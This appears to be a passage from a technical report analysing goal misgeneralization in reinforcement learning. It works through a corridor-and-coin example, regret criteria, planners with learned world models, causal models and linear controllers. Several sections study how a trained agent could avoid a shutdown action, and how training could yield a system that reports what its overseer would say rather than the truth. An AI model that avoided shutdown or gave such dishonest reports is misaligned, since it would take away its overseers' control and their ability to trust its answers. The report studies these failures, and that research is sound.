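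The table compares the three familiar policies with a fourth, *avoid the coin*, which takes the coin when it is in cell 10 and otherwise always steps away from it. The proof of Theorem 1 constructs this policy in this example. When the coin is on the agent's left, stepping away leads to cell 10, as the proxy goal requires, and when the coin is on the agent's right, the proxy goal permits any move.

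| Policy | Return with the coin elsewhere | Training return | Loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0.762 | 0.6524 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.349 | 0.6483 | 0.0041 |
| Right-or-random | 0.321 | 0.6480 | 0.0044 |
| Avoid the coin | 0 | 0.6448 | 0.0076 |

*Go right* finds the coin in the 45 of the 100 rare levels where it lies to the right of the start. *Right-or-random* always finds it eventually but often takes a long time. Each loses more than half of the achievable return in deployment but less than half a percentage point in training. With a tolerance of 0.01, every policy in the table passes.

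The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which a policy loses a return of 1 on every rare level. *Go right* loses only 0.41 on average, so with ε = 0.01 it would still pass if up to 2.4% of the training episodes put the coin elsewhere. For *right-or-random* the limit is 2.3%. In the narrow range between these limits, good training performance rules out the random walker but not the proxy pursuer. This order depends on where the rare episodes put the coin. If they always put it on the agent's left, *go right* would earn nothing in them, and training would rule it out first.

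The theorem and the table both measure failure by the distance from the best achievable return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this measure doesn't distinguish outcomes that are merely less than ideal from harmful ones. They propose comparing an agent with the *baseline value*, the value people would get without deploying it. An empty corridor earns 0, so *go right* and *right-or-random* are both better than no agent, despite their large regret.

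In the first section's example with a penalty of 1 at cell 10, *go right* ended with a negative return and the random walker with a positive one, so only the competent policy did worse than no agent. This result depends on where the harm lies. Marklund and colleagues first tried to define catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would bring about, but dropped the idea because the answer depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. They rejected random behavior as a standard for a similar reason. In the game Minecraft, an agent that pressed buttons at random would change almost nothing, but there could be environments where random actions do enormous damage.

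### Training against the worst levels

Expected return averages over the training levels, so rare levels have little effect on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an alternative criterion, *minimax expected regret*. It evaluates each policy on the distribution of levels where that policy's expected regret is greatest, and favors the policy for which this greatest regret is smallest.

By their Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the optimum on this criterion is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment. This holds because the opponent could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret in deployment is at most its regret against the opponent. That regret is at most ε above the smallest that any policy can achieve, which is 0 because a policy that can see the level can act optimally in each one.

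The theorem's statement mentions the proxy goal, but the proof never uses it, and the bound does not depend on α, β or C. Because the opponent may put all the weight on a single level, the policy can lose at most ε on any level. The theorem therefore rules out competent proxy pursuit for the same reason it rules out any other way of losing more than ε.

In the corridor, *go right* does worst when the coin is in the cell just to the agent's left. The best return there is 1 and the policy gets 0, a regret of 1. *Right-or-random* does worst when the coin is in cell 0 and the agent starts in cell 4. The best return there is 0.73 and the policy gets 0.17, a regret of 0.56. Both regrets exceed any sensible tolerance.

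Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must meet the minimax criterion to within ε. The policies that meet the criterion are therefore exactly those that are safe against all such shifts. The criterion is a good target, but it can't be used to predict how a policy that misses it will fail.

The guarantee has conditions, most of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues spell out. Designers don't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing, but they must be able to train on distinguishing levels, for instance in a simulator, once the search for high regret has found them. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the search can't find any. The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, and designers may well have specified it carelessly for situations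 they hardly thought about. The deployment levels must belong to the family from which the opponent can choose, so the guarantee would not cover a corridor with a coin that moves during the episode.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. If two levels look alike to the agent but require opposite actions, any policy must have some regret in at least one of them, so the smallest worst-case regret is no longer 0. Once a policy reaches this minimum, reducing its regret in easier levels doesn't improve its worst-case regret. The loss in deployment can then exceed ε by up to the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in deployment.

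Replacing regret with return doesn't work, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' analysis of that case helps clarify the label "goal misgeneralization". Under *maximin expected value*, the opponent chooses the levels in which the policy earns least. If some levels are impossible, for example because a wall seals off the cheese, the opponent can choose those every time, and every policy earns 0. An agent that does well on the other levels then scores no better than one that does nothing.

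Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as a theorem that the criterion is "susceptible to goal misgeneralization", but they prove only that some policy meets the criterion and earns a low return in deployment. They construct this policy by giving it the smallest permitted return on every level that the opponent doesn't choose, and it need not pursue a proxy. When they trained agents in this way, the agents didn't perform capably in any kind of level. By the definitions in the previous section, that is a capability failure, so a low return alone doesn't establish goal misgeneralization.

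### Where competence enters as a premise

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from goals instead of policies. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state of an MDP, including states the agent didn't visit in training. The paper's *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited in training.

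In CoinRun, for example, the coin was at the end of every training level, so the set of goals consistent with good training performance includes both goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

Here the proxy survives because of a gap in coverage, but Theorem 1 also lets a proxy survive in levels that training covers, if they are rare enough to keep the loss within the tolerance. Krakovna and Kramar's set is stricter, because it requires perfect agreement with the best behavior in every state visited. If 1% of the corridor's episodes had put the coin elsewhere, training would eventually have visited every state, and the set would have excluded a goal that sends the agent past the coin.

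Krakovna and Kramar use the training-compatible set to ask whether a trained agent would let people switch it off. The agent arrives in a new state from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. One action there shuts it down permanently, and the others lead to states it can visit repeatedly. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, that the agent discounts later rewards only a little, and that training has given it a goal drawn uniformly at random from the set.

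The corridor is a small instance of their theorem. In training, the coin was always in cell 10. Now the agent stands in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 2. A step to the left ends the episode, so it corresponds to shutdown. A step to the right lets the agent keep moving among cells 3 to 10, which gives it eight states it can revisit.

If stepping left is the best choice under some goal, the final state must have a higher reward than each of the eight other states, because the agent could collect any of their rewards repeatedly (even after discounting, the total is worth at least three visits). Swapping the final state's reward with that of cell 7, for example, makes it best to go to cell 7 and keep returning there. Training never visited either state with the coin in cell 2, so the new goal is still compatible with training. The same swap works for each of the other seven states and produces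 a different goal each time.

So for every training-compatible goal that makes the agent step onto the coin, at least eight make it walk away. With n revisitable states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which here is 8/9, or about 89%.

This would predict competent pursuit of an unintended goal, although the goal need not resemble anything in training. The definition lets the rewards of all unvisited states vary freely, so the agent might head for cell 4, cell 7 or the right-hand end. CoinRun's "end of the level" is only one of a great many possible goals, and drawing goals with equal probability gives it no special weight. Modeling a learner that tends to carry over what it valued in training would require a different assumption.

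The predicted competence is one of the premises. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a reward function and chooses the best actions for it in states it has never visited. They end with six simplifying assumptions that they would like others to relax or test. The first is "The agent learns a goal during the training process". The list omits acting optimally for that goal in new states, although the proof depends on it. They describe the learning algorithm as producing an optimal policy "on the training data", but their argument about swapped rewards concerns what an optimal policy does after training, in the new state.

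The conclusion fails without this premise. Suppose the agent in cell 3 has learned a goal for which it should walk away from the coin, but can't work out how to act on that goal in unfamiliar surroundings and moves at random. Half the time, it takes the coin on its first step. Otherwise it wanders the corridor, but a random walk between the coin and the wall is certain to reach the coin eventually and end the episode. In Krakovna and Kramar's terms, such an agent shuts itself down by accident. The training-compatible goal set and the agent's learned goal are the same as before.

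One could also assume that training picks with equal probability among fixed rules instead of goals, where a rule assigns left or right to every state. The candidates are all the rules that step right in the ten states of the original training. They are perfect in training and can assign either direction to each of the 100 states where the coin is elsewhere, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A typical rule is a random mix of lefts and rights, so the agent usually ends up moving back and forth between two neighboring cells or pushing against a wall, at a spot that varies with the coin's position. A single step in the wrong direction traps the agent in a loop, so it reaches a coin k cells away only if the rule points toward the coin in all k states on the way, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. On average it earns 0.16, against 0.76 for *go to the coin*.

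Only one rule in 2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion, is optimal for the proxy goal, because such a rule must step right in all 55 states where the coin is on the agent's left. Given perfect performance on the same training episodes, if we draw a goal and assume the agent acts competently, we predict that it will go purposefully to some place, whereas if we draw a policy, we predict that it almost certainly won't.

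No real learning method samples uniformly from either collection, so neither figure is a forecast. Krakovna and Kramar's premise is still more plausible for some agents than for others. An agent that has memorized a reaction to each situation has no learned reaction to use in a new one. If the agent stores a goal and plans its actions by looking ahead, it can run the same procedure in new states, and whether it acts competently there depends on how well it can predict the effects of its actions.

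## Agents that plan with a learned model of the world

The simplest agent that plans by looking ahead has two learned parts. Its *transition model* predicts the results of its actions, and its *reward model* estimates how good a state is. To choose an action, the agent uses the transition model to predict where each of many possible plans would lead, adds up the estimated rewards along the way, and starts on the plan with the highest total.

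Ngo and colleagues use the 2018 system PlaNet as their example. PlaNet also learns to infer the current state from past observations. At every time step, it generates many sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead, scores them, and uses the scores to refine the sequences. A single neural network without separate parts might also learn to plan internally, but Ngo and colleagues say the extent to which such networks do this is an open question. With a planner like PlaNet, one can at least identify the part that contains the goal, and then work out when better predictions lead to worse results.

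### Better predictions with a right and a wrong goal

The agent is again in cell 5 of the corridor and the coin in cell 2. The agent now plans with a transition model in which each step goes in the chosen direction with some probability and in the opposite direction otherwise. In reality, steps always go in the chosen direction. If several plans score equally, the agent picks among them at random. One version's reward model gives 1 for reaching the coin, and the other's gives 1 for every step that ends in cell 10. The table shows the return each version earns under the intended goal.

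| Prediction of the transition model | Reward model: coin | Reward model: right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps always go the opposite way | 0 | 0.81 |
| Steps go either way with equal chances | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Steps go the chosen way 51% of the time | 0.81 | 0 |
| Steps always go the chosen way | 0.81 | 0 |

With the second model, the agent expects the same result from every action, so both versions move at random. A model that is right 51% of the time is enough for them to tell which action is better, and both then walk straight to their goals. This small improvement in the model raises the return of the agent with the right goal from 0.28 to 0.81 and lowers that of the agent with the wrong goal from 0.28 to 0.

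Training would have ruled out a model that gets left and right backwards, but a planner could end up with one if someone swapped the controls after training. An agent pursuing the right-hand end would then walk left by mistake and pick up the coin.

### How accurate the predictions must be

In the corridor, a hint of the right direction is enough. For an arbitrary MDP, the *simulation lemma* bounds how much a planner loses through its prediction errors. Lobel and Parr (2024) write in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how agents should explore.

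The lemma measures prediction errors by *L1 distance*, the sum over possible next states of the absolute difference between true and predicted probability. If the model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong next states, the distance is 0.1. Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and action. Suppose also that the learned rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is γ, so the highest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

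Fix a policy. Let V(s) be its real expected return from state s, and V̂(s) the return that the transition model predicts. Both count reward as the agent's reward model does. Let P(s′) and P̂(s′) be the true and predicted probabilities that the policy's next step leads from s to s′. The reward for the first step is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V̂(s′)

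Call the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state Δ. The first sum is an average of such gaps, so it contributes at most γΔ. The second sum is the effect of putting probability on the wrong states. At most ε/2 of the probability is misplaced, and moving it can change the expected return by no more than the full range of V̂, which is 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

Δ ≤ γΔ + γε / (2(1 − γ)), which gives Δ ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

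This is the simulation lemma for a single policy. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the first equation repeatedly, which shows the gap is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the path the policy really takes.

A planner compares policies, so its prediction errors can hurt it twice. It may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses. Let π° be the policy that is really best under the learned reward, and π̂ the one that looks best to the planner. Then

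V(π°) ≤ V̂(π°) + Δ ≤ V̂(π̂) + Δ ≤ V(π̂) + 2Δ

The middle step holds because the planner chose π̂, the policy with the highest predicted return. So the planner loses at most 2Δ = γε/(1 − γ)² in return, as measured by its own reward model.

With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 and the bound is 90ε. An error of ε = 0.01 allows a loss of 0.9, and ε = 0.1 allows a loss of 9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in the second case. The bound is this large partly because the lemma is loose. Lobel and Parr point out that the lemma allows the model to misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than the total probability. They track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the true one, and prove the tightest possible bound for a single policy. Doubling their bound gives losses of at most 0.86 and 6.2 for the same two errors.

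Agents that give more weight to distant rewards need more accurate predictions. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. At ε = 0.01, the original lemma allows a loss of up to 99, and the tighter one allows about 66.

The derivation doesn't use the intended goal, so it applies equally to a planner whose goal is wrong. In the corridor with the coin in cell 2, an agent that goes from cell 5 to the right-hand end arrives on its fifth step and earns 1 per step from then on, for a proxy return of 0.9⁴/0.1, or 6.56. Taking the coin ends the episode, so going straight to it earns an intended return of 0.81 and gives up all 6.56. Every slower route gives up more proxy return per unit of intended return, so the agent must give up at least 8.1 units of proxy return for each unit of intended return.

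If ε = 0.01, the planner can lose at most 0.9 of its proxy return, so its intended return is at most 0.9/8.1, or 0.11. The random walker earns 0.28 in the same level, so the formal model predicts competent proxy pursuit with a lower intended return than random behavior. If ε = 0.1, the permitted loss of 9 exceeds the 6.56 at stake, so the bound rules out nothing, not even a walk straight to the coin. A small ε is sufficient for competent proxy pursuit but not necessary. The model that was right 51% of the time had an L1 distance of 0.98, and its agent still walked straight to the right-hand end.

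*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with a separate term for reward errors. If the learned reward differs from the intended one by up to ε_R in some state, this adds ε_R/(1 − γ) to the gap between V and V̂. For the agent that pursues the right-hand end, ε_R is 1, because its reward model gives 1 in cell 10, where the intended reward is 0. The extra term is therefore 10, which equals the highest possible return, and improving the transition model does not reduce it.

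### Accurate predictions where they matter

The lemma uses the worst error in any state, but errors in states the agent never visits may be harmless. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proves a finer version that weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. For example, if the transition model wrongly predicts that cells 0 to 4 are impassable, an agent going from cell 5 to cell 10 loses no reward.

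A single model error on the way to the goal can ruin the plan. In Jiang's example, an agent must cross a grid to reach a star, but a row of obstacles with one gate blocks the way. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode. The model is correct everywhere except at the gate, which it wrongly predicts is closed, so no plan reaches the star in the model. Jiang proves that without further assumptions such a model can be useless, because the agent may have to try the obstacles one by one, as it would without a model.

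The same thing can happen to a proxy goal. Suppose the corridor agent's transition model is correct except that it predicts a wall between cells 7 and 8 whenever the coin is not in cell 10. From cell 5, no plan reaches the right-hand end, so all plans score 0 and the agent moves at random. Half the time it reaches the coin in cell 2 first, and half the time it reaches cell 8 first. From cell 8 its model predicts a clear path, so it walks straight to cell 10. One wrong prediction therefore gives a mixture of the two failures, and an intended return of about 0.26.

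An agent can fail incoherently even if its model is accurate along the best path to the proxy goal, which here is the walk to the right. Suppose the model's only error is predicting that a step left from cell 5 leads directly to cell 10. The agent in cell 5 steps left and ends up in cell 4. The best plan then seems to be to return to cell 5 and use the shortcut, so it steps right, then left again, and repeats this forever. An agent that kept learning would correct the prediction after one surprise, but nothing in the corridor would correct its reward model (a later section examines the argument that this holds more generally).

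Accurate predictions in unfamiliar states are hard to guarantee. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner can get a good model by trying every action in every state many times. In that proof, the number of trials needed grows with the square of the number of states. The corridor agent visited ten of its 110 states in training, so its transition model can make correct predictions in the other 100 only by generalizing, for example by learning that a step right moves the agent one cell right wherever the coin is.

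The reward model has to generalize from the same ten states, and the planner doesn't make it more likely than the transition model to generalize wrongly. A transition model in which steps work only when the coin is in cell 10 would fit the training data perfectly, and so would a reward model that rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. The agent that pursues the right-hand end has learned two rules that ignore the coin's position. This is correct for the effects of a step but wrong for the reward, so moving the coin damages only the goal. If someone swapped the controls and left the coin in cell 10, the same agent's goal would still lead it to the coin, but its transition model would be wrong about which way each action moves it, so it would fail through lack of skill. In this model, which failure occurs depends on whether the shift affects something that the true reward depends on or something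 that the true effects of actions depend on.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats deterministic worlds and measures errors by the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. This is useful because the L1 distance between two different deterministic predictions is always 2, no matter how close the predicted states are. However, the approach requires that small differences between states not grow too fast from step to step. If they do, an agent may predict one step ahead well and still be unable to carry out any long plan.

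### A goal that still picks something out

Competent proxy pursuit also requires that the proxy still exist in the new environment. The right-hand end always meets this condition because every level of the corridor has one. Suppose instead that a lamp hung over cell 10 throughout training and the reward model learned to reward being under it. If the new corridor has no lamp, every cell gives the same reward and all plans score equally, so the agent moves at random even though its predictions are perfect.

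However, a learned reward model is unlikely to give every unfamiliar state exactly the same value. If it gives cell 7 a reward of 0.001 and every other cell 0, the agent goes straight to cell 7 and returns there as often as it can, just as it would if the reward were 1, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best. So losing the lamp can also make the agent purposefully pursue an accidental target. If that target changes with the position of the coin, the agent will be competent in each episode but will not pursue any one proxy goal across episodes.

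### Looking far enough ahead

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't plan a route to a distant goal. Suppose the corridor agent predicts perfectly and has a reward model that rewards reaching the right-hand end, cell 10, but considers only plans of three steps. From cell 5, cell 10 is five steps away, so every plan scores 0 and the agent moves at random. Once it reaches cell 7, some plans include cell 10, and it walks straight there. It reaches cell 7 before the coin in cell 2 with probability 3/5, and its average intended return is 0.23. With plans of five steps or more, it heads for cell 10 from the start and its intended return is 0.

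In this level, planning further ahead makes the agent more competent but worse for its designers. It also makes the agent depend more on its transition model. Lobel and Parr calculate that an error of ε = 0.1 can misplace up to 23% of the predicted probability after five steps and up to 40% after ten. An agent with a poor model might therefore earn more of its own reward with a shorter plan.

### Why robust competence requires a causal model

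The planner has an explicit transition model because its designers gave it one. Richens and Everitt (2024) ask in *Robust agents learn causal world models* whether any agent that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned an equivalent model, regardless of its internal design.

They describe the environment as a *causal model*, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its causes. Two further variables are the agent's decision and its *utility*, the quantity it should maximize. A distribution shift is an *intervention*, which changes how one or more variables get their values, for instance by moving an object or adding noise to a measurement. They consider *local* interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which shift has occurred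 but gets no further training.

By their Theorem 1, if an agent acts optimally under all such mixtures, its policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects its utility, for almost all environments that meet two assumptions. The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision.

For example, a coin is behind the left of two doors with probability 0.2 and otherwise behind the right, and an agent earns 1 for choosing the door with the coin. An experimenter forces the coin to be on the left with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The coin is then on the left with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches ½ at q = 0.375, so an optimal agent switches from the right door to the left at that point. An experimenter who doesn't know the original probability p can observe the q at which the agent switches and solve q + p(1 − q) = ½ for p, recovering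 0.2 from the agent's choices alone.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption of optimality. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the two-door case, an agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate of p would fall between about 0.18 and 0.22. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

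Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Theorem 3 holds for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. An agent that learned the model while pursuing one goal could therefore use it for a different goal without collecting more data. This helps explain how an agent can remain skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, since what it had to learn to find coins would also help it avoid them.

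But Richens and Everitt assume that the utility is known and stays fixed under the shifts they consider. They show what an agent must know if it has low regret for that utility, not which utility will result from training. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility, which excludes MDPs such as the corridor, where each step changes the agent's position. They expect that the result could be extended, because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

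### A causal definition of goal misgeneralization

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add a second utility to this framework. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Training rewards answers that look right to the developers, so they need to know when an agent might learn a different goal that earns the same rewards.

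They treat an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every distribution shift. The agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions, with respect to a utility, if its policy is optimal for that utility under each of them. Let U be the utility that training rewards and Ũ another one. An agent *goal misgeneralizes* on new distributions if

- it is robustly capable with respect to U on all the training distributions, and
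- on the new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some Ũ, but its policies are very suboptimal with respect to U.

Training is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if they have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. This is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' notion of a distinguishing level, which needs only one such policy. The level with the agent in cell 5 and the coin in cell 8 is distinguishing but doesn't show substantial divergence, because one of the policies that are optimal for reaching the right-hand end takes the coin. The level with the coin in cell 2 does show it, because every policy that is optimal for reaching the right-hand end misses the coin.

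Friedl and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that training may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes if it is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and if it may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. The proof takes an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. The ambiguity means this agent is also optimal for U in training, so training may produce it. But U and Ũ diverge enough that the agent scores very badly on U under some new distribution. In the corridor, this agent is the perfect planner whose reward model rewards reaching the right-hand end.

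They then apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose a system is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. By Theorem 5.2, if training doesn't favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's answer instead of an honest one. This can happen however much correct feedback the system gets on the training distributions.

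If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, Theorem 5.1 gives the stronger result that every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. But such an agent is doing what training rewarded, so the problem is the reward, not how the goal generalized.

The impossibility result depends on two assumptions, the first of which is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. They prove that such training can't guarantee the intended agent, but not that the other agent is likely. If the developers knew that a learning method strongly tended to produce honest agents, it wouldn't satisfy the assumption.

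The second is robust capability, and it determines the kind of failure. Since Lemma 1 requires an agent to be optimal only on the training distributions, indifferent training may also produce *right-or-random*. The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes such an agent because it isn't robustly capable for any nontrivial Ũ on the new distributions, and the proof avoids it by choosing an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. To predict competent proxy pursuit *rather than* incoherent failure, one would have to assume that training produces an agent that remains robustly capable for some goal after the shift. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, at least for decisions that don't affect the environment, that amounts to assuming that the agent has an accurate causal model there. (An agent that only imitates demonstrations may have no such model, and a later section considers what happens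 to it.)

### A reward model that pays for the means

So far the planner's wrong goal has been an assumption. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way a planner could acquire such a goal from learned rewards. People value things both for their own sake and for what they lead to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A method that learns rewards from such choices may assign reward to the vegetables in either case.

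Their model is an MDP with three states and two actions, *move* and *stay*:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. *Move* leads to the instrumental goal, but only with a small probability ε at each step (here ε is not a prediction error).
- In the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. *Move* leads to the terminal goal, and *stay* keeps the agent where it is.
- In the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

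The designers want the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to move whenever possible, accepting a penalty of 1 to reach the large reward. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, each round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and gives a total reward of 99, so the average reward is 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20, here 5, for the instrumental goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while completing the round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The agent that best pursues the learned reward therefore moves to the instrumental goal as soon as it can and never leaves. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible in this environment.

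Marklund and colleagues define *conflation* as mixing the true reward with the *value* of a state, which is the future reward expected from it under the best policy. The learned reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to a change of scale and a constant. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any fixed positive minimum degree of conflation β, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% is sufficient.

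They also show how learning from human choices could produce this. In their model, a person comparing two short sequences of events considers both the rewards during each sequence and the value of its final state. A common learning method assumes that only the rewards during the sequence matter. Theorem 2 shows that, with enough comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. An agent maximizing this reward again stays at the instrumental goal, averaging −1, as long as M exceeds a threshold that is slightly above 1 when ε is small.

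The model predicts competent pursuit of an unintended goal even though the transition model is correct and the environment is familiar. The rules and states are the same for the designers and the agent, but the agent's time is distributed differently across the states. Under the intended policy, it would spend about one step in 102 at the instrumental goal, so a slightly too high reward there would hardly matter, but an agent that optimizes the learned reward spends all its time there.

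A similar thing can happen in the corridor with the coin in cell 10. Cell 9 is valuable because it is one step from the coin, so suppose the reward model gives b for every step that ends there, as well as 1 for the coin. An agent in cell 9 can take the coin and end the episode, or move back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever, for a return of 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or 4.7b. If b is more than about 0.21, it never takes the coin. It then behaves much like the agent whose transition model wrongly predicted a shortcut at cell 5. Better predictions would fix that agent but not this one, which already maximizes the reward its model gives.

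Marklund and colleagues use their example to argue against the idea that rewards for intermediate steps merely help an agent do a task as a person would. They find that an environment is sensitive to the problem when high-reward states are hard to revisit often and some high-value states with rewards well below average are easy to revisit. Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold in real settings, where expected future rewards would influence a learned reward in a less regular way.

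## Linear models: when the target shifts and when the dynamics shift

Unlike a planner, an agent that follows a linear rule does not compare plans before it acts. A few lines of algebra are enough to determine which changes in the environment send it to the wrong place and which make it lose control.

### An agent that tracks a target

The example is invented for this report. An agent stands at position x on a line, and an action u changes its position by b·u. The number b measures how strongly actions move the agent, and in training it is 1. The agent should go to a target, and ĝ is its learned estimate of the target's position. It chooses

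u = −k(x − ĝ)

with k = 0.5. Its next position is x′ = x − bk(x − ĝ), and subtracting ĝ from both sides gives

x′ − ĝ = (1 − bk)(x − ĝ)

so each step multiplies the distance to ĝ by 1 − bk. In training this factor is 0.5. If the agent starts at 8 with an estimate of 5, it moves to 6.5, then 5.75, then 5.375, and settles at 5.

The factor does not contain ĝ. If the target moves to 0 but the cue that the agent relies on does not change, ĝ is still 5, and the agent goes to 5 as smoothly as before. This is competent pursuit of a wrong goal. If instead ĝ is correct but b changes to 5, the factor becomes −1.5 and the agent fails incoherently, jumping from 8 to 0.5, 11.75 and −5.125, each time landing further from the target.

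The setup is a small case of the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard control engineering problem in which a system responds linearly to actions and the penalty is a weighted sum of squared distance from the target and squared effort. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats it as the simplest nontrivial test for learning methods. When the dynamics are known, the best long-run rule is to act in proportion to the distance, as the agent does. For b = 1, a gain of k = 0.5 is best if squared effort is weighted twice as heavily as squared distance. With several dimensions, a matrix replaces the factor 1 − bk, and the system settles only if all the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions, have magnitude below 1.

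The table shows what happens under other changes. The agent always starts at 8 with an estimate of 5.

| Change after training | First three positions | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only the target moves | 6.5, 5.75, 5.375 | Settles at 5 |
| b = 3 | 3.5, 5.75, 4.625 | Overshoots, then settles at 5 |
| b = 4 | 2, 8, 2 | Swings between 2 and 8 forever |
| b = 5 | 0.5, 11.75, −5.125 | Swings ever wider |
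| b = −1 | 9.5, 11.75, 15.125 | Runs off to the right |
| Steady push of +1 per step | 7.5, 7.25, 7.125 | Settles at 7 |

A change in the dynamics has to be large to cause incoherent failure. The rule for b = 1 still brings the agent to its estimate if b is really anywhere between 0 and 4. With the costs above, the rule's total cost is only 0.3% higher than that of the best possible rule if b is 1.2, and 1.3% higher if b is 1.4, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves more generally that once the error in the estimated dynamics is small enough, the loss grows only with the square of that error. A small error is more dangerous if the system is unstable. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of three heat sources, each of which warms by 1% per step if left alone. A learner that estimates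 a slight cooling instead of a slight warming for one of them may cool that source too little, and its temperature can then keep rising even though the target temperature is correct.

The steady push makes the two failures hard to tell apart. The agent's estimate is right, but at 7 the push exactly cancels the agent's correction, so it stays there. An observer who saw only its positions would see it reliably go to 7 from any start and could reasonably conclude that 7 is its goal, although only the dynamics have changed. When b = −1, which reverses the controls, the agent moves away from 5 as steadily as it used to approach it, and an observer might conclude that it wants to be far from 5.

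A fault in how the agent senses its own position can make it settle at the wrong point or fail to settle at all. If it reads its position as s·x, it settles at ĝ/s as long as 1 − bks has magnitude below 1. With s = 1.25, it settles at 4. With s = 5, it swings back and forth ever more widely. With s = −1, a mirror-image view, it runs off to one side, and would end up pushing against a wall if the line had one. When Shah and colleagues flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of its map. It may have done something similar, though nobody has shown that it followed so simple a rule.

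With some exceptions, the model predicts competent pursuit of a proxy after a shift in the cue and incoherent failure after a large shift in the dynamics. This follows from the assumption that the rule for moving works equally well for every target and is separate from the estimate of where the target is. The planner in the previous section has the same structure, which is why the bound on its losses held for any goal.

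### When the target and a landmark disagree

The estimate ĝ has to come from somewhere. Suppose that the agent observes both the target and a landmark and sets

ĝ = w₁ × (position of the target) + w₂ × (position of the landmark)

If the landmark was at the target in every training episode, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Among these, a learner that minimizes the sum of squared weights sets both to one half.

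If the target is then at 0 and the landmark at 10, the estimate is 5, so the agent goes to 5 and stays there. Its skill is intact, and "go to the midpoint" describes its behavior in every episode, but an observer who considered only the target and the landmark as possible goals would find that neither fits.

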